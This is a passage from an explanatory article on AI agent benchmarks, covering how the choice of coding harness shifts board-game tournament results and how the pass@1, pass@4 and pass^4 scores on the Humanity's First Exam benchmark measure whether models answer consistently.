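| 72 matches, both games | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 72 matches, both games | Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.3% | 63.9% |
| 48 matches, both games (Splendor results shown) | Qwen3.8-Max | 33.3% | 91.7% |

In the first study, DeepSeek's model is ahead with OpenCode and Qwen's is ahead with Qwen Code, so the winner of a benchmark that used one harness for every model would depend on the harness. However, the reversal could be due to chance, because the estimated difference between the two models' gains is 30.6 percentage points, with an interval from −5.6 to 69.4, which includes zero.

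The result for Qwen3.8-Max is clearer but comes from only six pairs of matches, and Qwen Code did better in all six. If the harness made no difference and ties were impossible, all six pairs would favor the same harness with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues made four such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 12.5%. They treat the result as a reason to repeat the study.

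The true effect in Splendor may be smaller. In the main tournament, Qwen3.8-Max scored 20.8 points higher in Splendor with Qwen Code than with OpenCode, based on 12 matches with each. In Ark Nova, it scored 33.3 points lower with Qwen Code. GPT-5.6-Sol had almost the same average with Codex and OpenCode, but with Codex it scored 29.2 points higher in Brass and 20.8 points lower in Century. Some of these gaps must be noise, but they give little reason to expect one harness to be best for every game.

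### One correct try and consistent correctness

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent can do the same task twice. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Models answer without tools or an agent harness. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

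Kelly and colleagues distinguish three scores. Pass@1 is the share of single tries that are correct. Pass@4 asks whether at least one of four tries is correct, and pass^4 asks whether all four are. The family versions also take the variations into account. The five best of 18 models had these results:

| Score | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

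These models could answer a question from every family, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Focusing the benchmark on known weak spots helps measure consistency, but it also makes the failure rates higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

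The gap between pass@1 and pass^4 depends on how errors are distributed across questions. For a model with a pass@1 of 97%, if every question has a 97% chance of being answered correctly on each try, pass^4, the chance of getting all four tries right, is 0.97⁴ ≈ 89%. If the model always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 97%.

The distinction between consistent and random failures matters more for agents, because people may give them the same kind of task every day. An agent that always completes nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth has a 90% success rate, and its users can learn to do the tenth task themselves. An agent that fails a random tenth of its attempts has the same success rate, but someone has to check everything it does. Repeating each task several times would distinguish the two agents, but running more tasks once each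 would not.
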